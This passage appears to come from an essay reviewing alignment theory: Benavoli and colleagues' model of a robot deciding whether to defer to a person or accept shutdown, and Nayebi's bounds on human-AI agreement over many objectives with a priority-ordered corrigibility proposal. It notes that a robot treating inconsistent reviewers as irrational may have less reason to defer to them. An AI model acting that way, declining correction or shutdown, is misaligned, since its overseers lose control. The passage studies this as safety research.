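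Standards for a role don't settle every difficult trade-off either. A good assistant should be thorough and quick, but sometimes it can't be both. Its designers can specify how to weigh the two, which completes part of a ranking, or they can have the assistant ask which matters more.

### When people have to pick one

*Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon, 2025) studies when an assistant would leave a decision to a person. In the paper's model, a robot learns a person's utility function from their choices. It can then act, do nothing or defer to the person, who can let it go ahead or switch it off. The paper proves that the robot is always willing to defer to a fully rational person. If the person is less than fully rational, the robot can be relied on to defer only if it accounts for its uncertainty about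 what they want.

Gaps in preferences matter because people who train language models usually have to pick the better of two answers. A reviewer who can't compare a kinder answer with a more accurate one might pick one today and the other tomorrow. Benavoli and colleagues prove that this makes the reviewer look irrational to a robot that assumes complete preferences, so the robot may have less reason to defer to the reviewer. They conclude that assistants must allow for incomplete preferences.

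A robot could also mistake such a gap for a tie, and wrongly expect a small improvement to either answer to make reviewers prefer it. Letting reviewers say they can't compare two answers would help prevent both mistakes. The proof doesn't show how often reviewers can't compare answers, and finding out would take experiments.

Benavoli and colleagues also argue that no amount of success at its task could justify the robot ignoring an instruction to shut down. Giving shutdown this absolute priority violates von Neumann and Morgenstern's continuity condition, so ordinary expected utility can't represent the robot's preferences even if they are complete.

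### The cost of agreeing on many objectives

Nayebi's *Barriers and Pathways to Human-AI Alignment* (2025) asks how much people and AI systems must communicate to agree on many objectives. The later version, *Intrinsic Barriers and Practical Pathways for Human-AI Alignment* (2026), concludes that encoding "all human values" is inherently intractable.

In the model, N agents discuss M objectives. Each objective is a given function that assigns a number from 0 to 1 to every state in a finite set. The agents may start with different beliefs and information, and they agree when, with high probability, their estimates of each objective's expected value are within ε of each other. Nayebi proves that in the worst case they must exchange at least on the order of

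M·N²·log(1/ε)

bits, however much computing power they have. The model assumes that the agents are rational, that their messages arrive intact, and that each agent knows which states the others can tell apart. Nayebi argues that agreement can only be harder without these idealisations.

The bound is modest when there are few objectives. For one person, one AI system, 1,000 objectives and an ε of 0.01, it is about 27,000 bits (less than four kilobytes), ignoring a constant factor. It becomes impossible to meet only when the number of objectives is astronomical, such as one for each of the house's 2¹⁰⁰ histories. The conclusion about "all human values" therefore depends on how many separate objectives those values contain, a number the theorem doesn't provide.

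Nayebi proves stronger bounds under further conditions. If the agents first reach shared starting beliefs by a particular procedure, and each message changes their beliefs only gradually, the resources needed to reach agreement also grow in proportion to the number of states. For agents with limited computation that learn by sampling, they can grow exponentially with the number of states when rare events matter. But the model covers only agreement about each objective separately, so combining the objectives into one utility function would still require weights.

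In *From barriers to alignment to the first formal corrigibility*, Nayebi recommends agreeing on a small set of values for each use, and proposes five separate utility functions in strict order of priority. The first four protect human control, and the last covers the task. One commenter argued that communicating human values may be easy if an AI system can learn most of them from its training text and then needs only a short pointer to them. Nayebi replied that the system must still get the same information during training. The commenter agreed, but noted that 30 trillion words or word fragments of training text contain about 10¹⁵ bits, so some bits are much easier to provide than others. This answers the practical worry well, because the theorem is about the number of bits and not how hard each one is to provide.

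Another commenter objected that an agent with strict priorities will in practice consider only the first, because some action will nearly always have a slightly higher expected value on that priority, even if the difference is one in a million. Nayebi answered that the four safety functions depend only on what happens one step ahead. For example, the agent fully satisfies the first by waiting for a person's approval, whatever it predicts about the distant future. The commenter accepted that this works in theory, but thought it would be hard to build an AI system that looks only one step ahead on its first four priorities.
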